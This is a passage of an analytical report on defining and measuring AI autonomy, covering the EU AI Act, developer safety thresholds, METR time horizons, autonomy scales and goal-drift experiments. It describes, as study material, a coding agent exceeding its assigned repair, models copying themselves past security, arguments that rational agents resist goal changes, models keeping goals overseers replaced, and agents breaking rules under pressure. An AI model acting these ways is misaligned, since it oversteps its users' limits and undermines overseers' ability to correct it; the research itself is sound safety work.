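A second OECD paper, *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), suggests that few organisations use the highest level without limits. It draws on interviews with developers, companies and government bodies. A Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), reports that none of the 25 organisations said it had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. They commonly limited the agents' tasks and required a person's approval for payments, deletions and other irreversible actions. The sample is small and may not be typical, since only 25 of the 74 organisations contacted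 took part and nine of those were Japanese.

### The four test cases

The table applies the Act's two main requirements, and then repeats the exercise with the ISO/IEC meaning of "autonomy".

| System | Some independence from people? | Infers how to produce its output? | AI system under the Act? | And with the ISO/IEC meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
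| Loitering munition | Yes | Debatable | Outside the Act's scope | Outside the Act's scope |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The thermostat is independent enough to count as autonomous under the Act, but it falls outside the Act because it only applies a rule that people wrote, so it is not an AI system. The ISO/IEC vocabulary did not class it as autonomous, though it was possibly an AI system under that definition.

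The taxi easily qualifies as an AI system under the Act. The Commission mentions self-driving cars as systems that predict and decide in extremely complex surroundings, and the taxi's fixed skills don't disqualify it. Qualifying alone brings no duties, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

The Act does not apply to the munition because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so it would not cover an unarmed version flown by a telecoms authority to find illegal radio transmitters. The Act would apply to that version only if comparing signals with a library counts as inference, which is unclear. The Commission lists "matching" among the operations by which knowledge-based AI systems reason, but it also excludes software that follows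 fixed, human-programmed rules.

The coding agent counts as an AI system whatever its reason for redesigning the product. If it was still trying to repair the test, it had an explicit objective. If it had taken up a project of its own, the Commission would allow for an implicit objective deduced from its behaviour. Its level of autonomy would be the same in both cases, because it did the same amount of work while the developer was away from her desk.

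## 2023 to 2026: autonomy in AI agents and in developers' safety policies

The phrase "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is ambiguous, and companies that build language models also use "autonomy" in two ways. Their safety policies treat it as a dangerous ability, and the companies test what a model could do unaided if allowed to. In their products, autonomy is a design choice about how much an agent has to involve its user.

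### What a model could do unaided

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, included "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in each category and promised not to release any model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place.

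A model with low autonomy could write code and use websites, but could not reliably combine such actions to copy itself to outside computers, improve itself or acquire resources. A model at the critical level could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, copy itself out past ordinary security, or do AI research on its own. The levels don't depend on who chose the goal, so a model that copied itself to a rented server would be at the critical level whether a thief told it to or it did so for a project of its own.

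OpenAI replaced the category with "AI self-improvement" when it rewrote the framework in April 2025. A model reached the high level if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached the critical level if it could fully automate AI research. An assistant that never worked alone for more than a minute could therefore reach the high level if it made researchers productive enough. OpenAI moved "long-range autonomy" to a second list of risks, which it would study without setting firm thresholds.

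Anthropic's policy changed similarly. An early version treated "low-level autonomous capabilities" as a sign of significantly higher risk. In March 2025 the company set two thresholds for AI research, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic and a higher one for dramatically faster progress. By 2026 its policy had a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applied whether the company had observed the speed-up or only expected it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A speed-up can come from thousands of small jobs that people assign and check, so meeting the threshold does not show that any model works alone for long, let alone picks its own research questions.

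These policies still treat autonomy and AI research as closely related, and so do outside testers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, combines the two in one line of work to predict which capabilities could lead to people losing control of AI, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability to work alone is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model takes.

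foxphilip, in *Explainer*, describes three steps. Researchers first record how long experts take over tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on those times. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%.

METR fits a curve for the second step. If *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success is

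*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose that β is 1 and *h* is four hours. The model then has an 80% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a sixteen-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is only one hour, which is the more useful number for anyone who has to rely on it.

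The leading models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, that have checkable answers. The horizon was growing roughly tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, had calculated the same rate from METR's previous figures and put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year.

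METR needed the harder tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. If a model completes nearly every task in the test, researchers have little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people often share the resulting chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The chart alone cannot show this, because software is an unusually favourable case for AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that programs can check software automatically and that errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified person has to judge the result, and in long-range planning an early mistake can spoil every later step.

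Time horizons also don't measure whether a model chooses its own goals, because METR sets the task and decides what counts as success. If a model abandoned a 20-hour task after ten minutes to build something more interesting, it would fail the task and its time horizon would go down. A much weaker model could also drop its task for one of its own, even if it could complete neither. However, a model that did adopt a harmful goal could get much further with it if it could do a week's work unaided.

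### How much the user has to be involved

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang criticise safety thresholds that depend on whether a model finishes a task alone. Suppose a company tests whether two agents can earn money online. One succeeds by itself, and the other fails because it stops for approval before the last step. The company might rate the second agent as safer, although a user could make it just as dangerous by approving that step with one click.

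On their scale, the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, can work at any of five levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies the levels to a request for a report on generative AI's effect on the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and reads the sources, while the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
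| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, but asks which topics matter; the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something, such as a password or a yes to its chosen format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its activity log and switch it off |

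The "user" is whoever made the request and may be another AI system. An agent could therefore consult its user at every step without a person seeing anything, so the level measures human oversight only if the user is human.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They would consider it where involving the user would make the result worse, for example because the material is too complex for the user to follow, or where the agent works in a closed environment and its mistakes can't affect anything outside.

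They also suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run. To find an agent's level, examiners would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it failed, they would offer approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. This procedure partly undoes the separation between autonomy and ability. An agent would get the same low level whether it failed alone because its developers made it wait for approval or because it wasn't good enough. A clumsy agent that never asked before deleting files could get a certificate that made it look safely dependent on its user.

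*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has its own five levels, AL0 to AL4, which it describes as measuring "operational independence". In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), Lee, Bu and colleagues count an agent as autonomous even if its user supplies the high-level goal, as long as the agent makes most of the decisions.

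Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do more to separate independence from goals. Their autonomy scale adapts the levels used for self-driving cars and runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. They separately rate an agent's effect on the world, the range of things it can do and the complexity of its goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools can do many more kinds of work than a Waymo car, but they rate the car higher for autonomy (A.4 to Claude's A.3) because it handles traffic without a person steering.

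Goal-setting appears only at the top of the scale for goal complexity. An agent at GC.4 can break a hard goal into many subgoals and balance them, and both Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at this level. An agent at GC.5 can also generate "its own goal structures in an unbounded way" and interpret vague objectives. It seems right to distinguish agents that set their own goals, but wrong to do so on a scale of goal complexity. The car that picks a random goal each morning sets its own goals, but they may be very simple, so it has no obvious level. And any good assistant can interpret a vague request without taking up a goal of its own.

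### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

Running an agent to find out how independent it is can be slow and sometimes dangerous. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, instead read the code that connects a language model to its tools and users. They rated ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

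- actions, from conversation only to running any code the agent writes
- environment, from tight limits on internet access and memory to free access to the local machine
- orchestration, from a fixed sequence of steps to interactions with no set end
- human involvement, from consulting the user every time to never doing so
- observability, from a clear display for users to no logs at all.

Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions, and seven got it for running without consulting the user. Three researchers rated the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well about orchestration (0.67) but poorly about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools, which are easy to miss.

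Code also doesn't fully show how people are involved. One agent may chat with the user while several others work unseen. Cihon and colleagues ask how to compare an agent that seeks approval after every mouse click with one that seeks it only after trying several searches. Their score excludes the goals an agent sets or pursues, because these depend on the model and on how people deploy it. An inspector could therefore give two agents the same score even if one tended to abandon its assigned tasks.

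### How long agents work alone in practice

The most detailed measurements of deployed agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic timed each turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more and gave it harder work.

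At the time, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. METR's figure is how long people take to do tasks without interruption, whereas Anthropic timed the agent itself, which may do an hour of human work in a few minutes. The gap therefore doesn't mean that users were leaving nine-tenths of the model's ability unused. Still, Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than people were giving them.

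Users changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Claude Code asks for approval until users change the default setting, and experienced users may attempt harder jobs.

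The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and rarely to change the requirements (5%).

Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high. Claude gave agents that automatically sent meeting reminders an average of 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy. Such agents work without supervision but do not choose their own purpose.

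These figures come from one company, which sells the product, and from a period when time horizons were much shorter than in late 2026. By then, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, some coding tools could work continuously through a backlog of tasks, with people stepping in only when something failed, though people still set the tasks.

AI agents that are free to act on their own do not always do so. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. The agents could edit their own operating instructions, and a timer prompted them every half hour to look for anything that needed attention. They could have written a list of steps and worked through it, but they very rarely did. Instead, they asked people for detailed instructions, even after the researchers had told one agent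 to act autonomously. Software faults partly caused this behavior, but it continued after the researchers had fixed the setup.

Shapira and colleagues place these agents at L2 on the six-level scale in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). An L2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a job. To reach L3, and so count as more autonomous, it must also notice when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control back to a person.

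### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues oppose building what they call fully autonomous agents, which can write and run code beyond set constraints. They rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text for the program to print. At higher levels, it chooses which tool to use, and then also how long to keep going. At all these levels, developers write the tools, so they can, for example, block any contact with outsiders. An agent that writes new tools for itself can create security holes that nobody foresaw.

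They then consider values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and find that many risks grow as people give up control, but find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of catastrophic decisions, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems that write code, because the warning computers did not do that.

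This definition concerns operational independence. Even in their sample program for a fully autonomous agent, the work starts from a user's request. If "fully autonomous" meant choosing one's own goals, the ban would no longer cover an agent that wrote dangerous code for an assigned task, which is the case they worry about most. It would instead cover an agent that chose its own projects but could use only three fixed tools, and the argument about unforeseen code would not apply to that agent. Their more general argument, that risk grows as people cede control, would still hold, because choosing the goal is a large part of control.

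Adewumi and colleagues define autonomy in terms of goals, and they oppose systems that develop their own objectives without responsible oversight. Of their twelve arguments, the one about existential threat depends on this definition, because it concerns a system that replaces its assigned goal with one that harms humanity. Several others do not, because a program that keeps a company's accounts exactly as instructed can still put bookkeepers out of work, repeat prejudices from its training data, and lead people to trust it too much. Banning systems that set their own goals would not prevent these harms.

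These arguments would fit their ban better if it applied to operational independence, but it could then cover much ordinary automation. The demand for oversight makes sense under both definitions and is probably the most durable part of their position. It is also vague, because they leave developers and others to decide what responsible oversight means for each use.

When an AI system causes harm, the public may not care much whether it chose only the means or also the goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking, people rated the AI's causal role at 62 out of 100 and the user's at 82. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were about 80 and 51. When the AI also chose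 the goal, they were 78 and 48, which was not a significant change. A jury might therefore blame an agent's makers as readily for a badly chosen method as for a goal the agent invented.

### The case for more independence

Someone who has to approve two hundred actions in an afternoon will probably stop reading them. Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping" and warn that an agent with the wrong objective could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky steps. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

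The experienced users who approved less and interrupted more give this view some support. But Anthropic did not measure whether their style of supervision prevented more harm, and it concedes that software is unusually easy to test and review. A user who spots a broken web page at once might not spot a bad clause in a contract. Independence is also more valuable where people cannot safely be present, as with the bomb-defusing robots that Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention.

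Adewumi and colleagues consider the broader claim that people slow progress and that society would advance faster without them in the loop. They answer that removing people would leave them with nothing meaningful to contribute, and that pairing people with machines is better. This answer concerns the value of human work more than safety, so it will not persuade someone who only wants a cure sooner.

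These are all arguments for operational independence. A company that leaves an agent to move its customer records to a new database overnight wants the records moved by morning, and would gain nothing if the agent could decide to do something else.

### The rules companies published in 2026

OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" (quoted in *Defining AI Agents*). The companies' rules for their models likewise allow independent work but give humans authority over its purpose.

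OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and people's instructions are usually the clearest signal of what they value. OpenAI expects more capable models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. An agent can therefore make hundreds of unspecified decisions overnight, as long as they serve its user's purpose.

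An agent has to infer that purpose, however, and can get it badly wrong even when it is trying to be faithful to it. For example, a coding agent might conclude that a developer who wants one test repaired would really prefer a better product. OpenAI's September 2025 version addressed this problem with an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out the subgoals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it has to ask.

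Microsoft's September draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent moving records overnight that lacked permission for one folder would have to leave it alone, even if it could find an administrator's password. These priorities do not limit how long an agent may work. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is evidence of the company's intentions rather than its models' behavior.

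### The coding agent on each scale

The table's last column shows whether the coding agent's place would change if it had dropped the repair to work on a project of its own.

| Measure | The coding agent's place | Does its reason matter? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A single run is not enough to estimate one | No |
| OpenAI's "model autonomy" (2023) | Depends on what else its model can do unaided | No |
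| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, or 5 if the developer could only stop it | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.4 | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, goal complexity | GC.4, or possibly GC.5 | Yes |
| Mirsky | L2 | No |
| Cihon and colleagues | Higher for actions if it can run any code, and higher for not consulting the user | No |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous if its code went beyond set constraints | No |
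| Adewumi and colleagues | Fully autonomous only if it set its own objective | Yes |

The agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale if it would have contacted the developer about a missing password, and at level 5 if it had no way to involve her. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it is at A.4 rather than A.3 because it made a critical decision without her input, though she could still stop it.

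The agent's failure to ask raises its level on Feng and colleagues' scale but keeps it at L2 on Mirsky's. A more autonomous agent in Mirsky's sense would have noticed that a small repair was turning into a new product and handed the decision back.

For Mitchell and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the developer's request counts as a constraint along with the permissions she gave the agent. If the request counts, the agent was fully autonomous, because it wrote code that went well beyond the request and presumably ran it.

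## 2008 to 2026: do AI systems change their own goals or domain?

Under the ISO/IEC definition, it matters whether the coding agent redesigned the product for its developer or dropped her task for a project of its own. Since 2008, theorists have argued that a rational machine would protect its final goal. More recently, researchers have tested whether language models keep the goals people give them. These results are easy to misinterpret because a system that seems to have changed its goal may only have misunderstood its instructions.

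### Why a rational agent would keep its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most capable goal-seeking systems would try to protect their goals from change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The reasoning is that an agent judges every action, including changing its goal, by the goal it has now.

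Imagine a forestry robot whose final goal is to plant as many oaks as possible. If it keeps this goal, it expects to plant 100 oaks. If it switches to roses, it expects to plant 10 oaks before the switch takes effect and 1,000 roses afterwards. Let *U* be the number of oaks that result from each option. Then

*U*(keep) = 100 and *U*(switch) = 10,

so the robot keeps its goal. The 1,000 roses count for nothing, because the robot is still deciding by the standard of oaks.

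Now a rose grower offers to plant 140 oaks if the robot switches. Switching is worth 10 + 140 = 150 oaks, so the robot should accept and give up its goal of growing oaks, because doing so results in more oaks. It has to trust the grower, though, because after the switch it will have no reason to make sure that the oaks get planted.

The argument therefore shows only that a rational agent will not change its final goal unless the change serves its present goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for such exceptions. Totschnig, who calls it "the finality argument", attributes to its supporters the stronger conclusion that a rational agent will never change its final goal.

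The argument also assumes that the agent can predict the effects of its actions. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, Dennis (2020) points out that no agent can do this perfectly, since a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. For example, the robot might accidentally replace its own goal by installing an update that it expected to raise its total to 110 oaks.

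Dennis adds that many systems don't look for the best option. A robot with little time to decide might take the first option worth at least 80 oaks. If the grower offered only 75 oaks, switching goals would be worth 85, and a robot that considered this offer first would accept it even though keeping its goal was worth 100.

### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig considers two simpler objections before his main one, and finds both inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes give up a political cause to devote themselves to their families, so perhaps machines could make similar changes. Supporters of the argument reply that people have no well-defined final goal, only a jumble of instincts and social influences. The second is that it seems unintelligent to pursue one goal without limit, like the machine in Bostrom's thought experiment that turns the whole universe into paper clips. Bostrom replies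 that a machine need not share human ideas of what is sensible.

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world. As the agent learns, it may interpret the words of its goal differently. Following the philosopher Petersen, he asks whether something still counts as a paper clip if the machine has already used up all the paper and everyone who could use the clip. If the machine decided that it does not, it would stop long before it had turned the universe into paper clips.

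He also argues that an agent's understanding of the world affects whether it considers its goal valid. As Dennis reads him, goals get their force from higher values, which an intelligent machine would develop for itself. It could then drop a goal that its values no longer supported.

The point about meaning is a good one, but a new understanding of a goal does not always change the goal. If the forestry robot discovers that half its "oaks" are beeches and stops planting them, it has only become better at recognising oaks. The paper clip case is harder because the original goal does not specify whether a useless clip counts as a paper clip. There may then be no fact about whether the machine has kept its goal, and it cannot preserve the goal just by leaving it unchanged.

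The point about validity is easier to dispute. If a machine stops making paper clips because they no longer serve humanity, a supporter of the finality argument can say that its final goal was always to serve humanity. Dennis describes a machine with this kind of goal hierarchy and expects that Totschnig would deny it full autonomy because its top goal stays fixed. She doubts that a fixed top goal should rule out full autonomy, because many people would call a machine fully autonomous if it took up and dropped projects so flexibly.

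Totschnig could answer that the highest values can change too, but he would then need to explain what guides that change. People seem to manage without a fixed highest value by adjusting their goals and values to fit one another. A machine might do the same, but it would not be the kind of agent the finality argument describes.

The two arguments are therefore about different machines. A machine that has a precise final goal, predicts accurately and consistently chooses the best option would keep its goal unless changing it served that goal, while a machine with vague or competing goals might not. Totschnig claims only that a fully autonomous AI is possible, not that anyone could build one today. Current language models have no precise final goal that engineers can look up, so theory alone cannot predict what they will do.

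### Able to change its goal, but never doing so

If engineers gave the forestry robot permission to edit the file that contains its goal, it could replace "oaks" with "roses" without anyone's help. But it would not do so as long as it expected that leaving the file unchanged would result in more oaks. If the ISO/IEC definition requires only the ability to make such a change, the robot would be autonomous even if it never planted anything but oaks.

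The robot can be capable of an action it will always reject, just as people can burn down their own houses even if hardly anything would persuade them to. It would switch for 150 oaks, so its record of refusing may only mean that nobody has offered it enough. An inspector would learn more by checking what the robot can edit, and what would lead it to make an edit, than by watching it plant.

Some real agents have similar access, including those that Shapira and colleagues tested. The software gave the language model these agents' operating instructions at every turn, so an agent could change its assigned goal by rewriting its instructions. This would not necessarily affect any goals that the model had acquired in training.

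### Leaving goal changes to people

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let its makers correct it, change its goals or shut it down. If the finality argument is right, systems will not be corrigible by default. If the forestry robot's makers decide they want roses instead, a corrigible robot would let them change its goal, even though it expects 10 oaks if it lets them and 100 if it stops them.

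Corrigibility is close to the opposite of autonomy in the ISO/IEC sense, because a corrigible system leaves changes to its goal to people, while an autonomous one can make them without outside control. But a robot that could not change its own goal and also prevented its makers from changing it would be neither autonomous nor corrigible. On the ability reading, a robot could be both if it sometimes switched from oaks to roses by itself but returned to oaks whenever its makers told it to.

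Developers who want control over a system's goals therefore need it not to change those goals itself, but to let people change them. Training for one may make the other harder to achieve. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, warn that agents that hold firmly to their goals may also lack corrigibility. A model that has learnt to ignore everyone who tries to change its goals might ignore its developers too.

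### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A flower shop asks an AI agent to keep it stocked with tulips, and after a week the agent is buying vases. The table gives four possible explanations and the evidence that would support each.

| Explanation | What happened in the shop | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed final goal | The agent stopped pursuing tulips and took up vases for their own sake | It used to buy tulips in similar conditions, and it keeps buying vases after the owner clarifies the request, even when they don't help with tulips |
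| New instrumental goal | A supplier was giving away tulips with each vase | It stops buying vases when the offer ends |
| Misread instruction | The agent took "tulips" to mean tulips ready for display | It stops when the owner says that she wants only flowers |
| A goal that was never the intended one | Training had taught the agent to buy whatever earns the most, and vases do | New copies of the agent also buy vases whenever they earn more than tulips |

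An AI system clearly sets its own goals only when its final goal changes. Adopting a new instrumental goal is ordinary planning. An agent that misreads a request is still trying to do what its owner asked, and an agent whose training went wrong may have had the same goal all along.

An agent can also fail because it lacks the necessary skill or loses track of its instructions. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways of losing track. In "commitment drift", the intention is missing from the text the model is working from. In "binding drift", the intention and its object are both in the text, but the model loses the connection between them. An agent told to leave the March invoices alone might lose the rule altogether, or apply it to the May invoices. Neither mistake involves choosing a new goal, but a single "goal drift" score could include both.

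According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), there is still no accepted way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. Its example of drift is an agent that optimises for a misinterpretation of what people intended, which would count as a misread instruction in the table.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a well-known early experiment on unintended goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles skilfully. It had apparently learnt to reach the end of the level, not to collect the coin. Its goal did not change when the coin moved, so this was not goal-setting autonomy.

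### Goal drift in a trading simulation

The coin experiment concerned a goal learnt in training, but people usually give language-model agents their goals in words. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept to such goals. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No share served both goals, so every purchase showed which goal the model was following.

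In one experiment, the agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while news articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal. A pension fund might write that its members needed higher returns, for instance, but no message directly told the agent to change its goal. Arike and colleagues calculated a drift score as

drift = *φ*<sub>b</sub> − *φ*<sub>e</sub>,

where *φ*<sub>b</sub> is the share of available money that the agent put into the right companies in a run without pressure, and *φ*<sub>e</sub> is the share in the test. If these were 80% and 60%, the score was 0.2. They counted negative results as zero.

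All four models drifted when the system prompt simply described the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", almost eliminated the drift.

The effect of the stronger prompt suggests that the agents had partly misread their instructions. Human fund managers might also wonder whether repeated complaints from investors were meant to change their brief. But the effect doesn't prove a misreading, since a firm reminder could also restrain an agent that was starting to adopt a different goal.

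Another experiment tested whether an instrumental goal could become permanent. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until a specified condition was met, such as the fund reaching a certain size, and then to return to its main goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always switched back. Even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which took more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), it bought the right shares, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the main goal after 16 quarters, even without outside pressure. When Arike and colleagues added pressure and asked which goal it was pursuing, it named the wrong one in most runs.

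GPT-4o mini's behaviour looks more like a changed final goal, because a means seems to have replaced the end it served. But the agent may just have been copying its own earlier behaviour. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, and found that agents became less able to pursue their goal the more of these strings they had seen. A new goal of writing random strings is not a plausible explanation for this. Replacing the earlier phase with one long message of repeated text had much less effect, so the length of the conversation was probably not the main cause. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for copying only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

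An agent's answer about its goal is not conclusive evidence either, because the same record of profitable trades that leads it to buy the wrong shares could also lead it to name profit as its goal.

Even if the pressure did change an agent's goal, the agent may not have set the new goal itself, because the emails kept suggesting a particular alternative. An agent that adopts whatever goal its correspondents keep suggesting has little autonomy from them. The failure to return from profit to emissions, which occurred without any pressure, is therefore the more interesting result for the ISO/IEC definition.

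### Drift inherited from another model

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 quarters.

The newer models did worse when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, whose record showed a drift from profit towards low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued this drift. The "thinking" versions of Claude and Gemini, which reason at length before they act, usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to that goal.

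A record of someone else's decisions is ambiguous evidence of what an agent should do. New employees who find that their predecessor never followed the written policy might conclude that it no longer applies. Menon and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they stated explicitly that the agent had to use its whole budget, including shares it already held, GPT-5 mini went from imperfect to consistently correct behaviour. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain the models' behaviour.

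In a version where the agent had to switch back from an emissions goal to a profit goal, several models put new money into the right shares but kept their old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agents to sell the old shares. But an agent that spends all its new money on the right shares has not obviously abandoned its goal. It may have overlooked part of the instructions or planned badly.

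In the experiment closest to a test of corrigibility, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, while the standard version and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The models that didn't switch may have resisted the change, or they may have missed it, because the researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the new goal. Either way, they kept a goal that people had tried to replace, which is nearly the opposite of changing a goal without permission.

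The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, agents had instructions to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths among critical patients put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift much better there than in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than running a fund, and mention that models may also have their own preferences about whether insurance status or medical need should come first.

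### When instructions conflict with training

Such preferences matter more in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave three coding agents, running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, 12 programming requests in sequence and one rule to follow throughout. In one project, the rule was to pass on user records without removing personal details, under an authorised agreement. Comments in the code called for removing those details. They began as friendly suggestions, and the strongest was a notice that external auditors had found a critical breach.

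GPT-5 mini broke this rule almost every time with the comments and never without them. In another project, a rule told agents to save time by skipping a repeated security check. Under pressure from comments, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. When the rules favoured privacy or security and the comments argued against them, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly obeyed the rules, but comments led Grok Code Fast 1 to break a rule that protected privacy.

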